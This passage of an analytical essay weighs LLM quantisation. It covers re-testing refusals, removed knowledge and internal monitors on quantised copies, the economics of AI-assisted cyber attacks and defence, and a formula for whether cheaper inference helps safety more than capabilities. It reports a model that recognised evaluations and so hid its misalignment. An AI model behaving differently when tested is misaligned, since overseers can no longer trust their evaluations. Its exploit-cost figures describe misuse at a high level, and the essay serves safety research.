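The size of the effect varies widely. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, knowledge scores recovered by only 0.06 to 0.07. *DurableUn* (2026) reports no recovery at 8 bits for any of seven methods. At 4 bits, the method with the most thorough unlearning also had the largest relative recovery, about 19-fold, but its score rose only from 0.008 to about 0.15. That experiment stored the unlearning in an adapter, and merging the adapter into the main weights gave different results. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method whose unlearning held at both 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some of their usefulness.

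The same arithmetic might explain some of the lost refusals. Safety training usually comes late, and Ouyang and colleagues found that weights tend to change very little at that stage. Nobody has shown that this happened in Kadadekar's models, but the possibility is a reason to be suspicious of any safety property that a developer added with light training at the end.

### What to test again, and when to stop

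The simplest protection is to run the whole safety evaluation on the exact version that customers will use. If that costs too much, a company can repeat the most informative checks in this order:

1. **Record the settings.** Note the measured bits per weight, the precision of the activations and attention cache, and the software. Include the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, point out that safety tests usually treat such choices as fixed details. A change to any of them calls for new tests.
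2. **Test refusals and quality together.** A good quality score should never excuse a version from safety tests. Stop the release if refusals fall by more than a limit set in advance.
3. **Test any removed knowledge.** Stop if dangerous material has come back, even partly.
4. **Compare answers one by one.** Use the same prompts for both versions and count changes in each direction, separately for each group of people and each language. Stop if one group is clearly worse off, even if the average hasn't moved.
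5. **Test longer, open-ended work.** Use at least two judges from different model families, and have people check a sample of the answers.
6. **Test any internal monitors.** If the safety case relies on particular features, check that they still respond to the same text and that switching them off has the same effect. Stop relying on any monitor that fails.

Kadadekar's ten-point threshold is useful for sorting results but far too lenient for deciding whether to release a model. If refusals fall from 98% to 88%, the share of harmful requests that the model answers rises sixfold, from 2% to 12%. Smaller changes take more prompts to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 96%, a tester needs about 1,100 prompts for each version, assuming the two sets of results are independent. With 100 prompts, the tester would usually miss it.

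A researcher who studies a quantised copy should test whether the finding also holds in the original model. If the finding concerns a behaviour, the original should behave the same way on the same prompts. If it concerns a feature, that feature should correlate highly between the two versions, and switching it off should have the same effect in both. A good average correlation across thousands of features doesn't show that a particular feature carried over. If any of these tests fails, or if the researcher can't run the original, the finding applies only to the quantised copy.

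These checks use up part of what quantisation saves. Running both versions of the trillion-parameter model side by side takes five servers, which cost about $2,900 a day to rent. One day of this uses up roughly a quarter of the $12,000 a week that a researcher saves by renting one server instead of four. Some checks are much cheaper. Xu and colleagues offer a 35-minute audit of refusals, which would cost $14 on one eight-card server, though a model this large might take longer.

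A company with millions of customers would save far more from quantisation than it would spend on even a thorough set of tests. The tests would be a greater burden for a small safety group, particularly if it chose the 4-bit copy because it couldn't get four servers. Capabilities researchers have less to check, because if 4-bit rollouts produce a better model, they don't need to know whether the 4-bit copy's features match the original's.

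## Account for misuse and defence

Lower running costs help every user, including criminals, who have even less to check than capabilities researchers do. Someone who wants a quantised model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it, only needs the exploit to work. If rounding has also weakened the model's refusals, the exploit is easier to get.

How much this matters depends on how much extra harm the saving would allow and how much it would help defenders.

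### From cheaper training to cheaper inference

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, studied what happens when training gets cheaper. Training a model to recognise photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fall like this means that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect) and that anyone who spends as much as before gets a better model (the performance effect).

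In their model, the biggest spenders reach a dangerous capability first, then smaller companies, then individuals. By then the biggest spenders have better models, which they may be able to use for defence.

The same reasoning applies to inference, with the money someone spends on one task taking the place of the training budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of about $85 per 100 million tokens, 30 million tokens would cost about $26. If the price halved, someone with $13 could make the same attempt, which is the access effect. Someone with $26 could use 60 million tokens, which is the performance effect.

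In a study of the same simulated network, AISI found that progress rose with the logarithm of tokens used, and that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. At that rate, halving the price, which doubles the tokens a budget buys, would add at most 18%, and the 1.3-fold saving from moving 4-bit weights to ternary would add at most 7%. Newer models made far more difference. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 with Opus 4.6 eighteen months later.

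The gain is larger on AISI's narrower cyber tasks. When the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models went from reliably completing tasks that take a human about 2 hours to completing ones that take 14. If the relationship is smooth, doubling the tokens would allow tasks about 60% longer, and 1.3 times the tokens would allow tasks about 19% longer.

Pilz and colleagues' model fits inference badly in one important respect, because someone who pays to train a model then has it, while someone who can afford more tokens still needs access to weights. If the weights are closed, the provider can monitor requests and ban customers, so a lower price doesn't help a customer who has been banned.

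The performance effect is also weaker, because cheaper inference mostly lets people get more out of existing models. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once models reach it, extra money stops helping the biggest spenders, and cheaper tokens let everyone else catch up.

### Models that anyone can download

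Users can run an open-weight model without going through a provider. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index.

The gap may be somewhat wider in cyber security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

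Quantisation has little effect on when a company publishes its weights, but it affects who can run them. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026). The next table shows how much memory it would need at different bit widths, and the largest model that could fit at each width on a high-end consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The figures include only the weights, so the real limits are a little tighter.

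| Bits per weight | Memory for GLM-5.2 | 80-gigabyte cards | Largest model on a 32-gigabyte card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 | 16 billion parameters |
| 4.5 (4 bits plus scales) | 419 GB | 6 | 57 billion |
| 1.58 (ternary) | 147 GB | 2 | 162 billion |

Anyone can round published weights to 4 bits, which cuts the hardware needed to run GLM-5.2 from three eight-card servers to one. A useful ternary version would need its own training run, so Am8ryllis's research would let more criminals run a large model only if someone paid for that training and published the weights. A safety researcher could train such a model and keep the weights private, though the published method might still help others train their own.

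Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Quantisation is only part of the reason, because better training also makes small models more capable.

Inference is already very cheap for people willing to use a provider. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. Halving the lower price would be unlikely to make such attempts affordable to a new group of attackers.

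Privacy probably matters more. As AISI points out, people can run copies of an open model on private systems that nobody monitors, and the developer can't withdraw them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies should check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity. People can run a model without renting from these companies much more easily if it needs two cards rather than nineteen.

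Arguably, downloaded weights matter less than they used to. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord considers a future in which the best results take 100 times as much inference. Someone who stole or downloaded the weights would still have to pay for that computing, so the weights would be worth less to them.

Quantisation only partly weakens this argument. Suppose a task used to cost $1 and now costs $100 because the model has to run for much longer. A fourfold saving brings it down to $25. Doing a million such tasks would still cost $25 million, so large-scale misuse remains far more expensive than before. But someone who needs to do the task only once could probably have afforded the $100. Ord raises this exception himself. A person seeking, say, the information needed to get a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few very good answers, and heavy inference could let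 more models provide them.

### Many attempts and one success

Some published tests include the cost of an attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report. Mozilla has since fixed a flaw that all six exploits relied on. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of spending.

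Kumari (2026) reports that Anthropic has also tested GLM-5.3, in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On a test involving flaws in part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview did so in 56. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. This doesn't contradict the failure against Chrome in Epoch AI's test, because Anthropic's researchers had told the model which flaws to use.

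Attackers benefit from cheap attempts because a single success may be enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attacker can afford 10 attempts. A 1.3-fold saving pays for 13, and a halving of the price pays for 20.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 13 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
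| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 10% | 65% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In the table, halving the price of tokens roughly doubles the harm only when success is rare but possible. An attacker who nearly always succeeds gains little from extra attempts, and one whose model can't do the job gains nothing. The Chrome test may be an example of this last case, although a better model might succeed at the same price.

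Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates the attacker's chance of success. If a model fails because it doesn't understand some part of the target, it will probably fail in the same way next time.

Cheaper inference seems likely to increase high-volume, low-value crime more than it increases attacks on valuable targets. If an attack works against a whole release of a browser, few attackers would give up at a cost of $1,000 but go ahead at $770. But a fraudster who sends personalised messages to a million people loses money if each message costs a cent and brings in 0.9 cents on average. With tokens 1.3 times cheaper, each message costs about 0.77 cents and the scheme makes a profit.

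### What defenders get for the same money

Defenders can run the same searches on their own code, and they often get the better model first. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Mozilla later fixed 271 more found by Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

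Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains how machines that find flaws cheaply could shift the balance towards defenders. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders can't check everything. Defenders could realistically aim only to make exploits too expensive for attackers without almost unlimited budgets. If machines can find nearly all the flaws, defenders can fix them and leave attackers little to exploit.

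An invented example shows when this works. A program has 100 flaws. At today's prices, its maintainers have a 50% chance of finding and fixing each one, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw to succeed. When the price of tokens falls, both sides can search more for the same money. In the last column, fixes for a tenth of the flaws never reach the program's users.

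| Price of tokens | Attacker's chance if every fix arrives | Attacker's chance if a tenth never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 92% | 94% |
| a half | 92% | 96% |
| a quarter | 69% | 95% |
| an eighth | 12% | 97% |

If every fix is delivered, a large enough fall in price gives defenders a decisive advantage. If a tenth of the fixes are missing, cheaper tokens help the attacker slightly, because extra searching finds flaws that the maintainers can't fix. A 1.3-fold saving would raise the attacker's chance by only one or two points in either column. The example treats all flaws as equally hard to find. In reality both sides tend to find the easy ones, which helps defenders, but attackers also benefit from the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

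Getting fixes to users is a serious problem in practice. The Firefox exploits worked because the fixes were public before users had them. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), the security firm Dream describes an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, less time than many organisations take to approve a patch. Experts told Axios they expected a gap of two to three years between attackers automating and defenders seeing the benefit.

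Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can patch quickly and get the patches to users. Mozilla has a dedicated security team and can update hundreds of millions of browsers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that older software, including the software in many internet-connected devices, has nobody to update it and sometimes can't be updated at all.

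Defenders also pay for staff. If each of the 271 fixes took ten hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, they would cost about $400,000, whatever the price of tokens. Automated bug reports can add to this cost, because maintainers have to work out which ones are real. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the reports became far more useful within a few months because of better models and better filtering.

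The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. After announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Defenders with access to such a model have perhaps four to seven months before attackers can do similar work with an open model that lacks the same safeguards. Cheaper inference lets defenders scan more code in that time. Pilz and colleagues note that large companies may be able to defend themselves by running more copies, even if the better model no longer offers an advantage.

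Open-weight models can also help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a shared defence helps only organisations that can install it.

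### Limits that cheaper tokens leave in place

Even a successful cyber attack may cost more in human labour than in inference. At $150 an hour, the 20 minutes of human attention in Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3-Flash would cost $50, compared with about $20 for the eight hours of inference. Halving the price of inference would reduce the total from about $70 to $60, or by 14%. A 1.3-fold reduction in price would lower the total by 7%.

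Criminals also have to choose victims, stay hidden and turn access into money. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* agrees that no single task limits most cybercrime, but argues that privately run agents could help with many of them. If agents took over most of the human work, inference would become a larger share of the cost, and making it cheaper would matter more. There is already some sign of this. Dream's researchers found that attackers had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

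AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. On a well-defended network, a hundred cheap attempts might only alert the security team.

Biological weapons have different limits, because making a dangerous pathogen takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as instructions. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop people even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. Extra tokens also help less here than in programming, where a model can test its code immediately. It may take weeks to learn that a laboratory experiment has failed, and AISI found that more computing does little where feedback is weak or absent.

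Inference is a small part of the cost of such a project. A hundred million tokens from GLM-5.2 cost $46, and quantisation might save half of that, a trivial amount compared with the cost of a laboratory. It matters much more whether a capable model is available and whether it refuses to help.

Better models may also be a poor defence against this kind of harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of someone using a fairly weak protein-prediction model to design a toxic agent. Even a much stronger model may not find a cure, however cheaply defenders can run it.

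## Weigh the two effects

Cheaper inference helps capabilities research, safety research and some kinds of crime. Comparisons of such effects usually start from differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because so many governments and companies act independently that some would break any ban. But people can affect how fast different technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

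In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. Their main precedent is clean energy, where governments supported low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from other technologies. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), recommends delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing defences, safety technologies and safer substitutes. This approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, which the paper calls "sometimes viable".

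Quantisation alone is closest to what Bostrom called a "neutral" development, one that helps attack and defence equally. Am8ryllis hoped that ternary weights would add a benefit for safety.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, may make a country more willing to strike first, even though it looks defensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology, and few people would call that protective today. Nielsen's partial answer is to have independent people with different views reassess each technology regularly. For quantisation, we can also estimate the effects on capabilities and on safety research without first deciding whether the technology is protective.

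He also takes seriously the objection that long-range foresight is foolish and that people should deal with problems as they arise. Sandbrink and colleagues answer that foresight sometimes works. Quantisation is a fairly good candidate for foresight because we can measure the direct saving now, though its effect on timelines remains a guess.

Nielsen also objects that Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if some people get around it, and public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies that had commercial potential. Differential development can include such measures, but they would do little to stop post-training quantisation because it is so easy to do.

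### A test with three numbers

A simple test compares how much safety work gets done before a given capability arrives, with and without the technique. It needs three numbers:

- *a*, how much faster capabilities advance;
- *b*, how much faster people can do the safety work that can be hurried;
- *q*, the share of safety work that is calendar-bound, meaning that it has to happen in sequence and more people or chips can't shorten it.

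In a year, the calendar-bound part yields *q*, as before, and the rest yields (1 − q)(1 + b). Together they come to 1 + (1 − q)b. But the number of years available is divided by 1 + a, so the total amount of safety work changes by the factor:

(1 + (1 − q)b) / (1 + a)

The total rises only if (1 − q)b is greater than *a*.

Suppose *a* is 7%, the earlier estimate for a developer that halves its inference costs when inference is 30% of its research and development compute, and *b* is 15%, about what a labelling project gains when it also needs a lot of human work. A capability that was ten years away now arrives about eight months sooner. If 30% of safety work is calendar-bound (*q* = 0.3), safety work per year rises by 10.5%, and the total done before the capability arrives rises by about 3% (1.105/1.07 ≈ 1.03). If *q* is 0.6, safety work per year rises by only 6%, and the total falls by about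 1% (1.06/1.07 ≈ 0.99).

A technique that also makes networks easier to understand would raise *b* further. At *q* = 0.6, *b* has to reach 17.5% to break even, so the interpretability gain would have to add 2.5 percentage points.

All these inputs are illustrative. The next table shows how large *b* has to be for the technique to break even.

| Calendar-bound share, q | b needed if a = 3% | b needed if a = 7% | b needed if a = 15% |
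|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 35% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 70% | 150% |

The sign depends most on *q*. Raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the required *b* by seven, while raising *a* from 3% to 15% multiplies it by five. There is some evidence about *a* and *b*, but nobody has measured *q*, and informed people disagree widely about it. The sign depends almost as much on *a*, the capability estimate. If inference is 60% of a developer's research and development compute, *a* is about 15%, and a *b* of 15% isn't enough unless *q* is zero.

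The formula also assumes that capabilities advance faster for the whole ten years. If cheaper inference gives only a one-off head start of two months, *a* averages about 1.7% over the decade, and even at *q* = 0.6, safety work rises by about 4%. This comparison is fair only if safety research keeps its full gain every year, and some of that gain will fade if safety discoveries also get harder to make.

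### Research that has to happen in sequence

In the formula, extra work of one kind can make up for lost work of another. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares, a long-standing alignment researcher, rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of what people can, is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if all 900 person-years of the other work get done in exchange.

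On this view, acceleration matters only if it leaves too little time for the longest piece. If progress is 7% faster, AGI that would have taken between 25 and 26.75 years arrives in under 25. Someone who thought every date between 5 and 45 years away equally likely would put the chance of landing in that window at about 4%. If AGI arrived only two months sooner, the chance would be about 0.4%. In all other cases, there was either too little time already or still enough afterwards. So even if Soares is right about the 25 years, a small acceleration does most of its damage in a narrow range of futures, where it removes any chance of finishing the longest piece in time.

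One commenter asked for numbers like these and guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. By that estimate, 7% faster progress would remove about a tenth of a doubling and reduce the future's value by 0.05–0.1%. Another commenter replied that superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone understood its basic shape.

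Soares offers a useful rule of thumb for telling the two kinds of work apart, based on how easily the work can be divided among many people. Observing how current systems behave is easy to divide, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds isn't. He points to general relativity, which needed years of one person's concentrated thought, and to fields where a new generation had to grow up with half-right ideas before anyone could replace those ideas.

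Some commenters thought this argument overstated the importance of theory, since engineering, for example, speeds up dramatically in wartime. The reply in the thread was that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve, even in principle, so it isn't an engineering problem that a large workforce could take on. Another objection is that a comprehensive theory may be unnecessary. If developers can align each generation of AI well enough to get its help with the next, practical methods might stay ahead of capabilities. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are a small step in that direction, though they worked on failures that were already well understood.

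Labelling features, auditing behaviour and running automated researchers are all easy to divide among many machines, so cheaper inference mostly speeds up the kind of work that Soares thinks is not the bottleneck. His clearest example of work that many people could do at once is "AI psychologising", which would require comprehensible minds and good transparency tools. If ternary networks were comprehensible, they would create more of this work without shortening the work that is hard to divide.

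### Time now and time later

The formula counts every lost month equally. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argues that losing time now may matter less than it seems. He was writing about language model agents, on which companies then spent far less than on the models themselves. Improving agents early uses up easy gains that developers would otherwise have made later, with more money. Christiano guesses that each day of acceleration now slows later progress by about half a day, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guesses that a day with very powerful AI systems is worth about twice as much to safety as a day now, because researchers can study real failures and governments pay more attention. On these figures, the half day gained later exactly offsets the day lost now.

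The example would change even if each day of acceleration gave back much less than half a day. At a seventh of a day, *a* would fall from 7% to 6%, and safety work would break even at *q* = 0.6.

Quantisation probably doesn't give back even that much time. Christiano considers the argument weaker for making language models more efficient than for improving agents. He expects software progress in general to give some time back and extra computing power to do the opposite. Quantisation is software, but it has much the same effect as extra chips. It could still give some time back, because a company that moves from 4 bits to ternary this year can't make the same gain again when chips are scarcer. But the experiments it runs on the freed chips may lead to further progress that no later slowdown offsets.

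Christiano would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately to improve safety, and expects capabilities researchers to make these improvements anyway. His case also rests partly on agents working in steps that people can follow. A commenter on the same post expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning instead, and cheap rollouts favour that kind of training.

There is good evidence that some safety research has to wait for capable models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this work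 had only recently become possible.

But acceleration can still be harmful even if later safety work is more valuable. Suppose ten years remain, and a year of safety work is worth 1 unit in the first eight and 2 in the last two, for a total of 12. Losing eight months from the early period would remove about 5.5% of the total, compared with about 11% for the late period. Developers will probably spend more on automated researchers as the technology improves, so cheaper inference may speed up AI development most in the late period. Safety teams should also gain more then if they use automated researchers too.

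Anyone using the test should record misuse separately, beside the factor, because its harm can't be measured in research hours and can begin as soon as criminals get a cheaper model. The entry should list who could run a dangerous model for the first time, which attacks would become worthwhile and what defenders would gain. The 1.3-fold saving from ternary weights seemed to add little to the more expensive attacks considered earlier. But when the factor is as close to 1 as 0.99 or 1.03, even a modest chance of a catastrophic attack could decide the overall judgement.

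### What others would have done

So far the comparison has been between a world with the technique and one without it. Someone deciding whether to work on it should instead compare what happens if they do with what happens if they don't.

Suppose industry would have adopted the technique a year later without the researcher, and the dangerous capability is ten years away. The researcher then adds only one year of savings out of the ten, so *a* falls from 7% to about 0.7% averaged over the decade. *b* also falls, from 15% to 1.5%, because safety researchers too would have had the cheaper inference a year later. Both effects shrink by the same factor, so if the technique did net harm before this adjustment, it still does, but less.

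The effect of an interpretability finding that nobody else would have made doesn't shrink in this way. At *q* = 0.6, the finding now has to add only 0.25 points to *b*, instead of 2.5, for the project to break even. This is probably the best argument for Am8ryllis's project, but it holds only if the finding is real and others won't make it soon.

People often claim, with little evidence, that others would have done the same work anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano makes a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models shortened timelines by a few days, partly because others would have used RLHF more as it became more important. A commenter objected that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ordinary training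 on good conversations would have worked almost as well, and that people would soon have noticed how good the models were.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects the general excuse that someone else would soon do the work anyway, arguing that markets only approach efficiency when competition is heavy. This is a fair objection for obscure research, but competition to cut the cost of inference is heavy, so a safety researcher who improves 4-bit rounding is probably only months ahead of industry.

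The logic-gate part of Am8ryllis's plan is different because it is more unusual. Soares thinks unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines, but might shorten them a lot if it does, because nobody else is about to have the same idea. A ternary RNN that beat transformers would be an example. The project could therefore be unique in its harm as well as its benefit, and assuming that industry is only a year behind might greatly understate the harm.

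### When understanding a network makes it cheaper

Interpretability findings can also speed up capabilities, which may offset some of the gain to safety. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways this can happen. A finding may directly suggest a better network, it may inspire someone else's capabilities work, or the tools may help developers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, but they suspected this was because interpretability was not yet good enough. They expect it to become more useful for both safety and capabilities as it improves.

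Stephen Casper, whose opinion is included in the post, observes that methods that make networks more interpretable often make them perform worse, and he counts compression among these methods. This usually limits how much such methods speed up capabilities, since companies don't want a worse model. Ternary networks may be an exception, because a company might accept a slightly worse model that is cheaper to run.

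Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines a case in which interpretability research inspired a new architecture. Anthropic's researchers had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what followed it. In December 2022, the *Hungry Hungry Hippos* paper used that work as inspiration for H3. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation needed for attention. H3 replaced most of the attention with a state space model, which carries a summary of the text forward much as an RNN does, so its computation grows far more slowly. The paper on Hyena, a follow-up architecture, also credited interpretability research.

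Wache thought these papers probably wouldn't shorten timelines much, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the best available. The case still made her more concerned about the risk of publishing. A commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but none had lasted as models grew, so H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

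That reply may underrate looser kinds of analysis. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, attributes numerous fundamental improvements to sustained study of how attention works, including its outlier values. Outliers are one of the main obstacles to quantisation, so a researcher who explains where they come from may make low-bit models cheaper or more accurate without intending to.

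Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. A researcher who has found one more circuit can publish it with little risk, but one who has a fundamental insight should first show it to a few trusted people. They advise caution because nobody can withdraw a finding once it is on the internet, and because a few findings will account for most of the effect, so five harmless publications are little evidence of whether a major one will be safe.

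Secrecy also slows down safety research. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* quoted the argument that software tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. The writer would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Six months in five years makes *a* about 10% in the formula. At *q* = 0.6, the tools would have to make the rest of safety research at least 25% faster. Good tools might do that, but a single paper about ternary weights almost certainly wouldn't.

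Other commenters thought the two kinds of progress could hardly be separated. One said it was "all one tech tree". Another complained that interpretability gives developers some slack by helping them understand their models, and they then use up that slack by building larger models or quantising them better. Hobbhahn and Chan's post gives Nanda's view that choosing what to work on matters more than deciding whether to publish. If a project is likely to be harmful once published, the researcher would usually have done better to choose another.

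### Three decisions

For a researcher considering the ternary-network project, the relevant saving is 1.3-fold, because developers already use 4-bit weights. This gives an *a* of 3–6% and a *b* of about 6% for safety work that also needs a lot of human time. At *q* = 0.6, an interpretability gain would have to add between 1.5 and 9 points to *b*. If industry would produce an equally good ternary model a year later, the required addition falls to between 0.15 and 0.9 points.

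The gain is also uncertain. If there is a one-in-four chance that people could read a competitive ternary model, the gain would have to be four times as large as if it were certain, or between 0.6 and 3.6 points. If the chance is one in a hundred, the gain would have to be between 15 and 90 points. One in four looks optimistic given the evidence so far.

The researcher should first run the four-way experiment proposed earlier, which doesn't require building a competitive model. Its models are far too small to sell, so it would barely speed up AI capabilities. If the results favour ternary weights, the researcher can publish the circuits and reconsider whether to scale up the training method. If they don't, the researcher would do better to work on sparsity.

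Before funding a quantisation tool for safety laboratories, a funder should ask what it would add to the free ones. Suppose 20 groups each rent an eight-card server for ten weeks a year at $4,000 a week, and the new tool would cut their bills by 10%, saving $80,000 a year in total. If the tool cost $300,000 to build, the savings would take nearly four years to cover that, and by then industry will probably have released something better. The funder could pay for the servers instead, which would help the same researchers without giving capabilities researchers a faster tool.

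The tool becomes more attractive if it includes functions that companies have little reason to build. It could let researchers read and change a quantised model's activations, compare features between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions, and repeat refusal tests automatically. These functions raise *b* while barely changing *a*, so they pass the test at any *q* below 1. A sensible grant would pay for these functions, and the tool would use existing software for the rounding.

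A developer that has found a way to move its models from 4 bits to ternary without losing quality faces a harder choice about whether to publish. It will use the method either way, so publishing only affects everyone else. Suppose publishing would speed up capabilities by 3% until rivals would have found the method anyway. If outside safety researchers gain 6%, the test fails at *q* = 0.6, because 0.4 × 6% is 2.4%, which is less than 3%. If most of them run automated researchers and gain 19%, the test passes, because 0.4 × 19% is 7.6%.

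The developer can get most of that benefit without publishing by giving safety groups cheap access to its ternary models. Interpretability researchers would also need the weights, under an agreement not to share them. This arrangement has drawbacks, since the developer chooses who gets access and outsiders can't freely check the method.

A developer should be much slower to release a quantisation method that works on finished models, because anyone could use it on published weights the same day. Only a few organisations can quickly apply a method that requires an expensive new training run.

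In either case, the developer can withhold the method but publish what it learns about safety, such as whether refusals and monitored features survive at such a low bit width. It should review the decision every few months and release the method if a rival publishes an equivalent one, because secrecy would then only keep the method from safety researchers.
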